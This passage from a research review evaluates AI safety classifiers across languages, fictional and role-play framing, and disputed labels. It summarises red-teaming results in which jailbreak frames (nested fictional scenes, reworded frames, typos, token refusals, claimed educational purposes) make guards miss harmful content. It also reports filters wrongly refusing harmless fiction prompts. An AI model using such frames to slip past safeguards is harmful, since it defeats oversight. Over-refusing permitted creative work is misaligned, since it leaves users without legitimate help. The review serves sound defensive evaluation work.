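Training data may account for some of the language gap. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard can do well in English and badly elsewhere because its training never tested its decision boundary in other languages. The results of *IndicGuard* (2026), a guard trained on English and ten Indian languages, fit this explanation. Its F1 for user prompts is 0.891 in English and averages 0.879 in the Indian languages. But PolyGuard was also trained on Arabic and Hindi, so including a language in training is not always enough.

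*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) examines how chat models respond to harmful prompts and finds that 22 of the model configurations it covers behaved least safely in English.

A guard can score equally well in two languages and still give different verdicts on the same prompts. If it is right on 88% of prompts in each language, its verdicts could differ on anywhere from 0% to 24% of them, depending on how many of its errors fall on the same prompts. *MrGuard* (2025) measures consistency directly as the share of prompts that receive the same verdict in both languages.

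Counting how many verdicts change between languages requires matched items, which most multilingual benchmarks create by translating English prompts. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that translation often loses local expressions and cultural meanings that determine whether a text is harmful. It generates its items directly in each of 13 language settings from local regulations, which avoids translation errors but provides no matched items for this count. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* suggests a benchmark of matched items that native speakers write in each language, which would let researchers count changes without relying on translation.

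## Do fiction, role-play and claimed purposes change the verdict?

Rewording and translation change the words of a request, but people also surround requests with other text when they ask for a story, give the chatbot a character to play, or explain why they want to know. Researchers call this surrounding text "framing". Correcting a typo never changes the right verdict, but framing a request as a story can, depending on what the story contains and what the policy forbids.

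### A crime in a story

Suppose a novelist asks for a chapter in which a retired burglar explains how to open a safe. If the method works, readers can use it as easily as they could a manual, so the fictional setting doesn't reduce the harm. A chapter that describes the burglar's nerves as she opens the safe, without explaining her method, doesn't teach readers how to do it.

*UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle text and images, allows fiction about illegal acts if the context makes clear that it does not endorse them, but forbids step-by-step instructions. A film-production policy in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) allows scenes of fraud, hacking and money laundering but no actionable advice. It also requires each scene to show the legal consequences, so a heist film in which the thieves get away would break the policy even if it contained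 no actionable advice.

Other policies cover the depiction itself. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, sorts conversations by OpenAI's moderation categories, which include depictions of violence and self-harm. A classifier that flags a battle scene under those categories is applying them correctly, whether or not a company wants to block the scene.

An output guard can tell a depiction from an instruction more easily than an input guard can, because it reads the finished chapter. An input guard sees only the novelist's request, which may not specify how much technical detail to include.

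Models often fail to distinguish harmful intent from usable guidance, even when given the text. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) had four general-purpose models judge the same texts under separate rules. One rule forbids harmful intent by the author, and another forbids usable guidance in the text. A question about how to kill someone and escape punishment breaks only the intent rule, because it contains no method. Llama 3.1 70B flagged it under both rules.

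When the two rules called for opposite verdicts, the models got both right on 6% to 53% of texts, depending on the model and dataset. On ToxicChat, the best result was 17%. Tossing a coin for each verdict would get both right 25% of the time, while giving the same verdict under both rules would always get one wrong. Zhang and colleagues derived the correct labels from GPT-4.1's ratings of each text, so some are probably wrong. On a sample of 200 texts, the majority of five human annotators agreed with 84% of the labels for intent and 98% of those for guidance.

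### A two-by-two test

To measure the effect of a frame, a tester needs a harmful and a harmless request, each with and without the frame. For example, the test could use an invented gardening website whose policy forbids usable advice on cheating in contests.

| | Plain request | The same request in a story |
|---|---|---|
| Should be flagged | How can I hide extra weight in a pumpkin before the village show? | Write a story in which an old gardener tells her niece, step by step, how to hide extra weight in a pumpkin before the village show. |
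| Should pass | How can I grow a heavier pumpkin before the village show? | Write a story in which an old gardener tells her niece, step by step, how to grow a heavier pumpkin before the village show. |

If the classifier misses the plain question about cheating, it does not apply the policy to this topic, and we can learn little about framing from its verdict on the story. If it catches the plain question but misses the story, the fictional frame has kept it from detecting the request. If it flags the plain question about growing pumpkins, that suggests it reacts to the topic. If it passes that question on its own but flags it in a story, it treats the story as a sign of harm.

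A single number can summarise how well the classifier still tells the two requests apart:

gap = share of harmful requests flagged − share of harmless requests flagged

The tester calculates the gap separately for plain and framed requests. On framed requests, a classifier that flags everything and one that flags nothing both have a gap of zero, even though the first misses no harmful requests and the second raises no false alarms.

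Another item can test depiction with a request for a story in which the gardener cheats and the judges catch her, but the method never appears. This story and the one that explains the method form a contrast pair, because both are about cheating but only one requires usable steps. The website's policy allows the story without the method, whereas a policy against any depiction of cheating would prohibit it.

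Many studies test harmful requests only inside a frame. For example, Young's requests presented as corporate business had no plain versions, so a miss could be due to either the frame or the request.

### Fifteen models and a science-fiction story

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), who also created GuardBench, tested all four cells in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*. They gave 15 models 100 plainly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones. Thirteen of the models were dedicated guards, and the other two were versions of a general-purpose Mistral model. One set of frames came from a published attack that places the request inside nested fictional scenes. Bassani and Sanchez also reworded this frame while keeping its logic, and tested the new version on the unsafe prompts.

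The table gives results for the science-fiction setting. Each group had 100 prompts, so every percentage is also a count.

| Guard | Harmful missed, plain | Harmful missed, framed | Harmless flagged, plain | Harmless flagged, framed | Harmful missed, reworded frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| MD-Judge | 3% | 70% | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 15% | 0% | 9% | 63% |
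| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 1% | 0% | 3% | 100% | 93% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 92% | 27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 1% | 0% | 1% | 100% | 36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 36% |

In the original frame, Llama Guard 2 and Granite Guardian 3.0 2B lost most or all of their ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The gap between the shares of harmful and harmless prompts flagged fell from 92 points to 10 for Llama Guard 2, which passed almost everything, and from 96 to zero for Granite Guardian 3.0 2B, which flagged everything. Counting only missed harmful prompts would hide the Granite model's failure, since by that measure Llama Guard 2 failed badly but the Granite Guardian models were nearly perfect.

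Granite Guardian 3.1 8B is an exception only in the science-fiction setting, where its gap inside the frame is 97 points. It flagged 99% of the harmless prompts when the setting was a spy film and 100% when it was a stage play, so testing only one setting would have been misleading.

When the frame was reworded, the four Granite models went from missing at most 2% of the harmful prompts to missing between 27% and 93%. If they had been detecting the request inside the story or the nested structure, they should have kept flagging the prompts, since the rewording changed neither. They had most likely learned the original frame's wording as a sign of harm, probably because that frame or something similar was in their training data. Bassani and Sanchez suspect as much but could not check because the training data is not public.

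They suspect the same of ShieldGemma, but the evidence is weaker. ShieldGemma 9B missed exactly as many harmful prompts with the original science-fiction frame as without it, and flagged no harmless prompts in that frame, so the frame's wording was evidently not what made it flag prompts. The new wording may hide the request better. Llama Guard 2 missed fewer prompts with the new wording, although Bassani and Sanchez describe it as more effective against every guard.

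No harmless prompts were tested in the reworded frame, so its effect on the gap between the flag rates for harmful and harmless prompts is unknown. Granite Guardian 3.0 8B missed 27% of harmful prompts in that frame. If it flagged few harmless ones, its gap could be as high as 73 points, compared with 8 in the original frame. The rewording would then have made the guard better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, even though it missed more of the harmful ones.

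The study also used 84 jailbreak templates from online forums, many of which assign the chatbot a role. MD-Judge missed none of the harmful prompts in these templates but flagged 89% of the harmless ones. Those flags may not be errors, because a company may want to flag anyone who tells a chatbot to ignore its rules, even if the request that follows is harmless.

A hundred prompts per cell are enough to establish effects of this size but not to rule out small ones. The study had no placebo, such as neutral text of similar length, so some of the effect may come from the added length. The guards were small, with at most about 9 billion parameters, and newer ones have come out. But they were widely used. As of February 2025, Llama Guard 3 8B alone accounted for 56% of guard model downloads from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

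### Typos and indirect wording

Results for a much simpler edit also looked different once harmless prompts were checked. When Bassani and Sanchez put one typo in each keyword, Llama Guard 3 8B's miss rate rose from 1% to between 6% and 13%, depending on the kind of typo, and the model flagged at most 2% of the harmless prompts. The Granite Guardian models missed at most 4% of the harmful prompts, but they flagged between 7% and 62% of the harmless ones, compared with between 1% and 3% without typos.

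In a third test, the researchers rewrote the harmful prompts by hand in indirect language, such as euphemisms. The Granite models missed 3% to 9% of these, Llama Guard 3 8B missed 32%, and the other models missed 21% to 51%. The researchers did not rewrite the safe prompts this way, so the results don't show whether the Granite models recognized the harmful meaning or again flagged odd phrasing.

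### Frames around the answer

Output guards must judge answers in which a chatbot frames harmful content with disclaimers or a stated purpose. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou and colleagues isolated the effect of this framing by adding sentences to otherwise unchanged answers. Six kinds of sentence made harmful answers sound safer, and three made refusals sound more dangerous. The table shows the share of correct "unsafe" verdicts that flipped to "safe" for four of the six.

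| Kind of added text | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed educational purpose | 12.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Token refusal | 8.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 19.9% | 1.7% |
| Reflection on ethics | 3.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Disclaimer | 2.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% |

These sentences had little effect on most of the judges, and the two they did affect had different weaknesses. Claiming an educational purpose worked on Llama Guard 4 but hardly affected GPT-4o-mini. A token refusal worked best on GPT-4o-mini and had less than half as much effect on Llama Guard 4. No sentence flipped more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's verdicts, which is about how often that model changed its verdict on identical text, so the study found no framing effect for it.

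The last two columns both show results for GPT-4o-mini, but with different grading prompts. The ordinary prompt included an instruction to judge content rather than tone, and even a warning that an answer can begin with a refusal and then supply the harmful details. The stricter prompt was shorter, with instructions to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and to grade only whether specific, usable harmful content was present. A token refusal flipped 19.9% of verdicts under the ordinary prompt and 1.7% under the stricter one.

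A stricter prompt could also reduce such flips by making the judge harsher in general. The refusals provide a partial check. The three sentences meant to make a refusal sound dangerous flipped 1.1% to 2.3% of correct "safe" verdicts with the stricter prompt and 0.4% to 1.9% with the ordinary one, so any increase in harshness under framing was small. But Zhou and colleagues put different sentences around the refusals than around the harmful answers, so they didn't test the effect of any one frame, such as the claimed educational purpose, on both.

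The effect also varied by subject. The claimed educational purpose flipped 35% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts on privacy violations and 33% on disinformation, but none on malware. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence blends in with prose better than with program code. Each subject had only a few answers, so these figures are rough.

### When the added sentence makes a claim

Critics could object that some of these sentences change more than style. A disclaimer adds only commentary, but a sentence about a university course adds a claim about the text's purpose, and a token refusal adds the claim that the chatbot has declined. If the added claim is relevant to the verdict, a changed verdict is not necessarily an error.

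Zhou and colleagues therefore counted the two groups separately. Sentences that only changed the tone flipped 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts and 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's. Sentences that added a claim flipped 5.3% and 6.2%, respectively. All four rates exceed the judges' noise floors, but most of the effect comes from the sentences that added a claim, which are the ones the objection applies to.

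The objection fails for a policy against usable instructions, because the instructions are complete and work equally well whoever asked for them. The claimed course is also poor evidence, since the claim appears in the chatbot's own answer and a chatbot normally cannot check whether a user is enrolled anywhere. The objection is stronger for a policy that makes exceptions for training or research. The right verdict then depends on whether the claim is true, which a classifier cannot determine from the text alone. Ray's agent judges had the same difficulty with instructions from an unknown source. A company that wants to make such exceptions has to verify its users in some other way and pass the result to the classifier.

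It is also unclear which words produced the effect. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their two most effective additions combine several elements. The token refusal, for instance, comes with a statement that what follows is hypothetical.

In *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had three sizes of the Qwen3 model write their own safety guidelines from examples of harmful and harmless prompts. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote that certain harmful requests should be refused even in a fictional context. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, wrote that clearly fictional prompts were acceptable, though it added a warning about real-world actions. The smallest model's average score for safe answers to harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones rose from 0.776 to 0.928 when it used the 8-billion model's guideline instead of its own.

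The guidelines differed in other ways, so the sentence about fiction may not explain the whole gain. The experiment also measured chatbots' answers, not a classifier's verdicts. Still, it shows that a model can resist a frame without refusing more harmless requests. On a set of prompts with claimed educational purposes, the 8-billion-parameter model handled 6.7% of the harmful ones safely without a guideline and 93.3% with its own. It refused none of the harmless ones in either case.

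### Frames can fool the people who label

Another classifier produced the benchmark labels in the study by Zhou and colleagues, so two human annotators checked a sample that included 100 flipped verdicts. They confirmed 90 as errors by the judge. The benchmark had labelled the other ten responses as refusals, but the annotators found usable harmful content in them. These responses looked like refusals written as role-play, and the role-play framing had apparently caused the labelling classifier to make these mistakes.

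Human labellers may make similar mistakes. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system that judges text against a written policy, reports that annotators of datasets such as HarmBench often missed violations in requests that used professional personas. Its evidence is a selection of cases where the system disagreed with the labels, so it does not establish how common the problem is. A two-by-two test reduces the risk because annotators can label the plain request first. The framed version then gets the same label if someone confirms that the frame has not changed what is being requested.

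### False alarms on ordinary fiction

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) finds requests for fiction in 195,271 ChatGPT conversations, or 34% of those it covers, though it counts anything imaginative or not grounded in real-world facts as fiction. If fiction makes up the same share of a service's traffic, a guard that wrongly flags 5% of fiction and nothing else will flag 1.7% of all conversations. By comparison, Anthropic's final system in the study by Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

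Writers do run into such false alarms. Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari (2026), in *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*, tested how well AI models help to design interactive stories. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Claude Fable 5's safety filter blocked four harmless writing prompts as dangerous cyber content, and blocked them again on several further attempts. Some refusals went away when the team repeated the prompt, which suggests noise. Others went away only after the team stated that the content was fictitious. That statement did not make the prompts safer, so in these cases the fictional framing changed the verdict from wrong to right.

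Studies of role-play companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend, partner or fictional character, provide larger samples. Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026), in *AICompanionBench*, collected conversations that Replika users had posted on Reddit. They asked 20 general-purpose models to sort 2,123 of these conversations into eight kinds of harm or mark them as harmless. On the 465 conversations labelled harmless, the false-alarm rate ranged from 3% for a small Qwen3 model to 90% for Mistral Medium 3. GPT-5.4 flagged 26% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 9%.

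The Qwen3 model's low rate is less impressive because its overall accuracy was only 53%, which means it categorized only about 41% of the harmful conversations correctly.

These rates do not apply to ordinary role-play, because Ren and colleagues kept only conversations that at least four of six screening models had called unsafe. The harmless ones are therefore unusually hard to classify. By that rule, the six models should also have an average false-alarm rate of at least 67% on the harmless conversations, but the published rates average 45%. Either screening and testing counted verdicts differently, or the models gave different verdicts the second time.

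In one of the false alarms, the benchmark's label conflicts with the policy the models were given. In a horror role-play, Replika narrates how a crowd turns on itself after losing its intended sacrifice. The benchmark labels the scene harmless because it is role-play, but some models classified it as physical aggression. There is a good case for that classification, because their instructions define physical aggression to include cases in which a chatbot "simulates" acts of physical force.

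A test of dedicated guards on companion role-play also gave mixed results. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had one language model play a user who pressed a companion towards some kind of harm, such as manipulation, infidelity, violence or self-harm. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the companion's answers. The test set has 528 unsafe and 329 safe examples. The shares below can be calculated from the paper's reported accuracy and F1.

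| Classifier | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, own policy | 23% | 9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, own policy | 47% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, companion policy | 46% | 19% |
| CompanionGuard, trained on the same kind of data | 74% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, companion policy | 71% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, companion policy | 94% | 73% |

GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest F1 of the classifiers tested, at 0.786, but it flagged nearly three quarters of the safe answers. A classifier that flagged everything would have scored 0.762, higher than any of the three existing guards. Many of the misses by Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard are probably due to their policies, which were not written with disloyal companions in mind.

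The safe examples are difficult here too. Most are conversations that Liao and colleagues cut off just before the answer that turned them harmful. A safe example and its unsafe continuation are close to a contrast pair, since they share everything but the last exchange. The paper does not report how often each classifier got both right.

False alarms were much rarer in role-play that nobody had selected for difficulty. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 flagged less than 0.7% of fictional characters' lines in simulated conversations. When Qwen3 8B played the characters in the ordinary way, Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.08% of lines by moral characters and 0.30% of lines by immoral ones. Nobody labelled the lines, so some flags may have been correct. The count also excludes flags in categories that do not concern content.

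Alarming words may cause more false positives than role-play does. *SelfGuard* (2026) presents a jailbreak detector for prompts that combine text and images, and tests it on harmless variants of 218 prompts. The detector flagged 18% of the variants that contained alarming words, and a smaller share of those that assigned the chatbot a role or a style.

None of the companion studies includes the same content outside a role-play, so they cannot show whether the role-play or the violence in it caused a false alarm. Testing a plain summary of the same events in each harmless scene, without the role-play, would allow that comparison.

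## How can a classifier be tested when the right label is disputed?

Measuring a classifier's miss and false-alarm rates requires a correct label for every test item, but informed people often disagree about the label near the edge of a policy. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five language models label chatbot answers about drugs and weapons from the BeaverTails dataset. Any two of the models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the answers. The researchers expect people to disagree more, because earlier studies found more disagreement among human annotators than among language models.

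### Mistakes, unclear policies and differing values

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement, which need different remedies. The invented examples below use the gardening website whose policy forbids usable advice on cheating in contests.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling mistake | Annotators have to judge the chatbot's answer. One flags a polite refusal because the user had asked how to cheat. | Clearer instructions and a new label |
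| Unclear policy | A user asks how to feed a pumpkin with milk before a show. The policy doesn't define cheating, so annotators have to guess whether milk counts. | A rewritten policy, then new labels |
| Differing values | The policy also forbids cruel jokes about other growers. Some annotators find a joke about a rival's tiny marrow cruel, and others find it affectionate. | A record of the spread of opinion, and a decision about whose view counts |

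The team looked for these sources in DICES 350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. They used software to learn simple rules that predicted which conversations each person would call unsafe, then compared these with rules learned from experts' labels. Some annotators mistakenly flagged a conversation whenever the user had written something harmful, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others flagged replies in which the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, and the policy did not specify whether that was good enough.

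Disagreement caused by differing values is harder to identify. Millennials were more likely than older annotators to object when a chatbot gave a friendly reply to a believer in a flat Earth and then moved on to Mount Everest. But that reply also changes the subject, so the unclear policy could explain this disagreement too. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the two sources of disagreement are not sharply distinct. To separate them, researchers could add a rule about changing the subject and have the same people relabel the replies. If the disagreement disappeared, the policy's wording was probably the cause.

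Personal characteristics may explain only a small part of the disagreement. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included, while features of the prompts explained 27.3%.

Even relabelling can leave the right label in doubt. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) presents new human labels for a sample of borderline WildGuardMix prompts that a strong guard had apparently misclassified. The new label reversed the old one for 27.5% of the prompts, so the guard may have classified those prompts correctly. But the new annotators agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.55), and replacing the old labels with the new ones raised the average F1 on held-out data only from 0.800 to 0.811.

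### One item, ten annotators

Suppose six of ten annotators flag the question about milk and four pass it, so the majority label is "unsafe". The table shows how three possible classifier scores would fare with a threshold of 0.5. In the last column, the classifier abstains on scores between 0.3 and 0.7 and sends the item to a human reviewer.

| Classifier's score | Accuracy against the majority label | Distance from the 60% share | Verdict with an abstain option |
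|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Right | 0.35 | Flags |
| 0.65 | Right | 0.05 | Abstains |
| 0.45 | Wrong | 0.15 | Abstains |

A score of 0.65 is correct when measured by accuracy, a near-perfect estimate of the annotators' opinion when measured by distance, and no verdict when the classifier can abstain. Accuracy also ranks 0.95 above 0.45, although 0.45 is closer to the 60% share. The abstain option avoids a forced choice, but its error rate means little without the share of items on which the classifier gave a verdict, because a classifier that always abstains makes no errors.

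*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), which describes a contest on learning from disagreement, uses the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences over all labels. For the score of 0.65, this is |0.65 − 0.60| + |0.35 − 0.40| = 0.10. For ratings on an ordered scale, the contest uses the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the ratings are. Predicting "slightly harmful" for a harmless item then gives a smaller distance than predicting "extremely harmful". Both measures treat the classifier's score as an estimate of the share of people who would flag the item. Developers train most guards on yes-or-no labels, so a large distance may only mean that they intended the score for a different purpose.

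The majority label can also change with the choice of annotators. If exactly 60% of all potential annotators would flag the question, only 63% of new ten-person panels would include at least six people who flag it. With a 60% cut-off, the other 37% of panels would label the question safe, and a classifier that flagged it would be marked wrong.

Majority votes can rank two classifiers in the wrong order. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) gives a constructed example in which one classifier is as accurate as a human rater, while another is better on positive items and worse on negative ones. The first ranks higher when the test uses the true labels or a single rater's labels, but the second ranks higher when the test uses the majority vote of three raters.

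Annotators can also split six to four for different reasons. Six may be sure that the question breaks the policy and four sure that it doesn't, or all ten may consider both labels reasonable and pick one because the form requires it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, therefore suggest letting annotators select every label they consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic language. The judge that the usual validation method ranked best did 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allows for several reasonable labels. They measured performance by their own criterion, so the figure mainly shows that the choice of method can change which judge is ranked best.

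### Training on the share of annotators

*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes Sójka, a Polish classifier whose training data kept the spread of annotators' opinions. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 texts, with seven or eight ratings per text on average. For each of five categories, the classifier learned to predict the share of a text's annotators who had chosen that category. A text that 66% of its annotators called hateful therefore had a different training target from one that all of its annotators called hateful.

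To calculate F1, Wróbel and colleagues still needed yes-or-no labels. They labeled a text "yes" for a category if at least 60% of its annotators had chosen that category, but they counted the classifier's prediction as "yes" if its score was at least 0.5. Because these cut-offs differ, a prediction that matches the annotators' share can count as an error. If four out of seven annotators choose a category, the share is 57% and the label is "no", so a prediction of 0.57 counts as a false alarm.

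Wróbel and colleagues also report the root-mean-square error, which compares the scores with the shares directly. It was 0.122 for the larger version of the classifier. This average covers all texts, most of which are clear negatives in any one category (only 4.5% count as crime, for example). A separate figure for texts with shares between 30% and 70% would be more informative about disputed items.

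The larger version had an F1 of 0.915 for sexual content but only 0.667 for hate, which Wróbel and colleagues attribute mainly to the subjectivity of hate speech. They leave out the usual statistics on agreement between annotators, arguing that these assume a single correct label. But such statistics also measure how much annotators differ, whether or not a correct label exists. Without them, it is hard to tell whether 0.667 is a poor result or about as good as a second group of volunteers would achieve.

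Estimating the share of people who would flag a text takes more annotators than many datasets have. With eight annotators, the estimate for a text that 60% would flag is typically off by about 17 points. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, note that three to five annotators per item is common. They simulated two models, one that matched the human ratings and one with 30% of its responses randomly altered, and calculated how many human ratings a test needs to tell them apart.

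On DICES 350, a test based on accuracy needed 5,000 ratings, with 40 people rating each conversation. A test based on the distance between the shares needed only 1,000 ratings, with 100 people rating each conversation. Those ten conversations may be enough to detect the difference but could hardly cover a safety policy. On a large set of social media comments, the accuracy test worked best with a single rating per comment, so no fixed number of annotators suits every dataset.

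### The "Controversial" label

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard can label content "Controversial" as well as safe or unsafe. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses this label for content whose harmfulness may depend on context, or that different applications may classify differently. A company can count such content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

The developers had few examples of controversial content, so they generated the label automatically. In early experiments, they had found that a model trained on a larger share of safe examples flagged fewer borderline items. They then proceeded as follows:

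1. They split the training data into two halves.
2. On each half, they trained a strict model and a loose model by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples.
3. They had each pair of models label the half that it had not seen.
4. They marked an item as controversial if the strict and loose models disagreed.

The label therefore marks items near the models' decision boundary. People may often disagree about these items, but the procedure doesn't measure human disagreement.

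Qwen Team trained the 4-billion-parameter version with and without the label to test its effect. The table shows F1 scores for prompts. The last row shows averages calculated from the published scores.

| Benchmark | Without the label | Controversial counted as unsafe | Controversial counted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
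| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.0 | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| Average | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation have permissive labels, so the loose mode improves the scores by about ten points. Aegis has stricter labels, so the strict mode scores better there. But using either mode on every benchmark gives a slightly lower average than going without the label. The average rises to 89.4 only if the better mode is chosen for each benchmark.

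Qwen Team's headline averages use whichever mode, strict or loose, scored better on each benchmark. On English prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version's reported average is 90.0, ahead of PolyGuard's 87.0. With a single mode throughout, it would average 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly behind PolyGuard, whose score did not benefit from such a choice. On English answers, it leads even with strict mode throughout, averaging 83.6 against the best rival's 79.9. A company can legitimately choose a mode to suit its own policy, but to compare guards fairly, a tester should either fix the mode in advance or allow two thresholds for every guard.

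Another approach is to label the severity of the harm and derive the verdicts from that. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FlexBench, a benchmark of 4,000 items that human annotators sorted into five levels from benign to extreme. Under the strict policy, every level above benign is unsafe, while under the loose policy only the top two are. An item in the middle therefore has a different but definite label under each policy.

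Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was 19.2% lower under the loose policy than under the strict one, even though Ding and colleagues set a separate threshold for each. Some of this fall comes from the smaller share of items that count as harmful under the loose policy. Half of the items are benign and the other four levels are equally common, so 50% are harmful under the strict policy and 25% under the loose one. If a classifier caught 90% of harmful items and flagged 10% of harmless ones under both policies, its F1 would fall from 0.90 to 0.82. At those rates, the change in harmful share would account for a little under half of the reported fall.

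### The same text under contradictory policies

A test can also give the classifier a written policy and make the correct label depend on it. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter classifier this way in *CoPE* (2025). Each training example pairs a text with a policy and a label, and the same text appears with opposite labels under different policies. For instance, advice on feeding pumpkins with milk would break a policy that bans it and comply with one that allows it. A model that has only learned what people usually object to would label the text the same way under both policies, and so get one of them wrong.

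The developers wrote a moderate policy for each of seven subjects, including hate speech and self-harm, and then four stricter or more permissive versions of it. For some subjects they also changed individual definitions, for example by removing a group from the list of those protected against hate speech. The method works only if each policy settles nearly every case, so they used a procedure they call binocular labelling to find unclear wording:

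1. The team drafts a policy, and a language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
2. A labelling tool based on GPT-4 applies both versions to the same texts.
3. The team reviews the texts that received conflicting labels and clarifies the policy.
4. The team repeats the process until the two sets of labels match with an F1 above 0.9.

This procedure uses sensitivity to wording to find ambiguous cases, so people don't have to read thousands of clear ones. Its weakness is that both sets of labels come from the same tool, so if the tool misreads a text under both versions, no person reviews it. Chakrabarti and colleagues require policies on which human readers would agree, but the procedure measures agreement between two runs of the tool.

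CoPE had an F1 of 91% for hate speech on texts and policies kept out of training, compared with 87% for GPT-4o. The test labels came from the same procedure as the training labels, which probably favoured CoPE. On an outside hate-speech dataset, both models scored 84%. CoPE scored only 73% for harassment, and the developers don't know whether the labels or the subject caused the low score.

Removing a rule is a more direct test of whether a classifier uses its policy. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) took items that violated a policy and deleted only the rules they violated, which changed the correct label to safe. DynaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter guard built to follow custom policies, changed its verdict to safe in 36% of cases. Qwen3 4B, a general-purpose model half its size, did so in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned step by step first. If these figures include items that a model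 had already called safe, they overstate how well models that miss many violations respond to the deletion. This could inflate the 64% figure, because Qwen3 4B without step-by-step reasoning had an F1 of only 26.9% with the full policy.

Testing a classifier under contradictory policies removes the dispute over labels, because each label is judged against the policy in force. People with different values can agree on every label in such a test and still disagree about which policy a company should adopt.

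### Should disputed items stay in the test?

The case for removing disputed items is that evaluators cannot count errors without knowing the right answers. If informed people would accept either verdict, marking one as wrong adds noise. It may also favour classifiers whose developers happened to use the same policy as the benchmark.

However, removing disputed items can raise a score a lot. Suppose a test has 800 clear items and 200 disputed ones, and a classifier agrees with the labels on 95% of the clear items and 60% of the disputed ones. Its accuracy is 88% on the whole test and 95% without the disputed items. The 95% fairly describes how it handles clear cases, but users will also send disputed ones.

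Which items developers remove also depends on who labels the dataset. If language models label it and the developers discard items with conflicting labels, only items on which such models agree remain, which may make the test too easy for similar classifiers. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset of images, requests and answers, removes some disputed items and records the disagreement about others. Its developers discarded images on which two models gave conflicting labels. They labelled other items on a five-level scale, reserving the "safe" and "unsafe" ends for unanimous verdicts and using the three levels in between for disagreement.

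PluriHarms, by Li and colleagues, argues for keeping disputed items because benchmarks made up of clear cases leave out the middle ground, where safety systems are most likely to fail. The study deliberately took 64% of its prompts from the middle of the range of harmfulness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the yes-or-no verdicts of the guard WildGuard differed from the human ratings by an average of 0.403, compared with 0.386 for random numbers and 0.364 for WildGuard's probabilities. This shows how much information a yes-or-no verdict discards on such items. Because a verdict of 0 or 1 is bound to be far from a rating near the middle, the result doesn't show that WildGuard draws the line in the wrong place.

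Measuring accuracy and consistency separately resolves much of the conflict. Disputed items don't belong in a single accuracy figure, because accuracy requires a correct label, but they can still test consistency, which requires only that two versions of an item mean the same thing. If the classifier passes one user's question about milk but not another user's rewording of it, it has treated equivalent questions differently, whichever verdict is right. Verdicts also flip most often near the threshold, as Pinneri and Louizos found for their ambiguous bin, so removing disputed items could hide much of the inconsistency that a test is meant to find.

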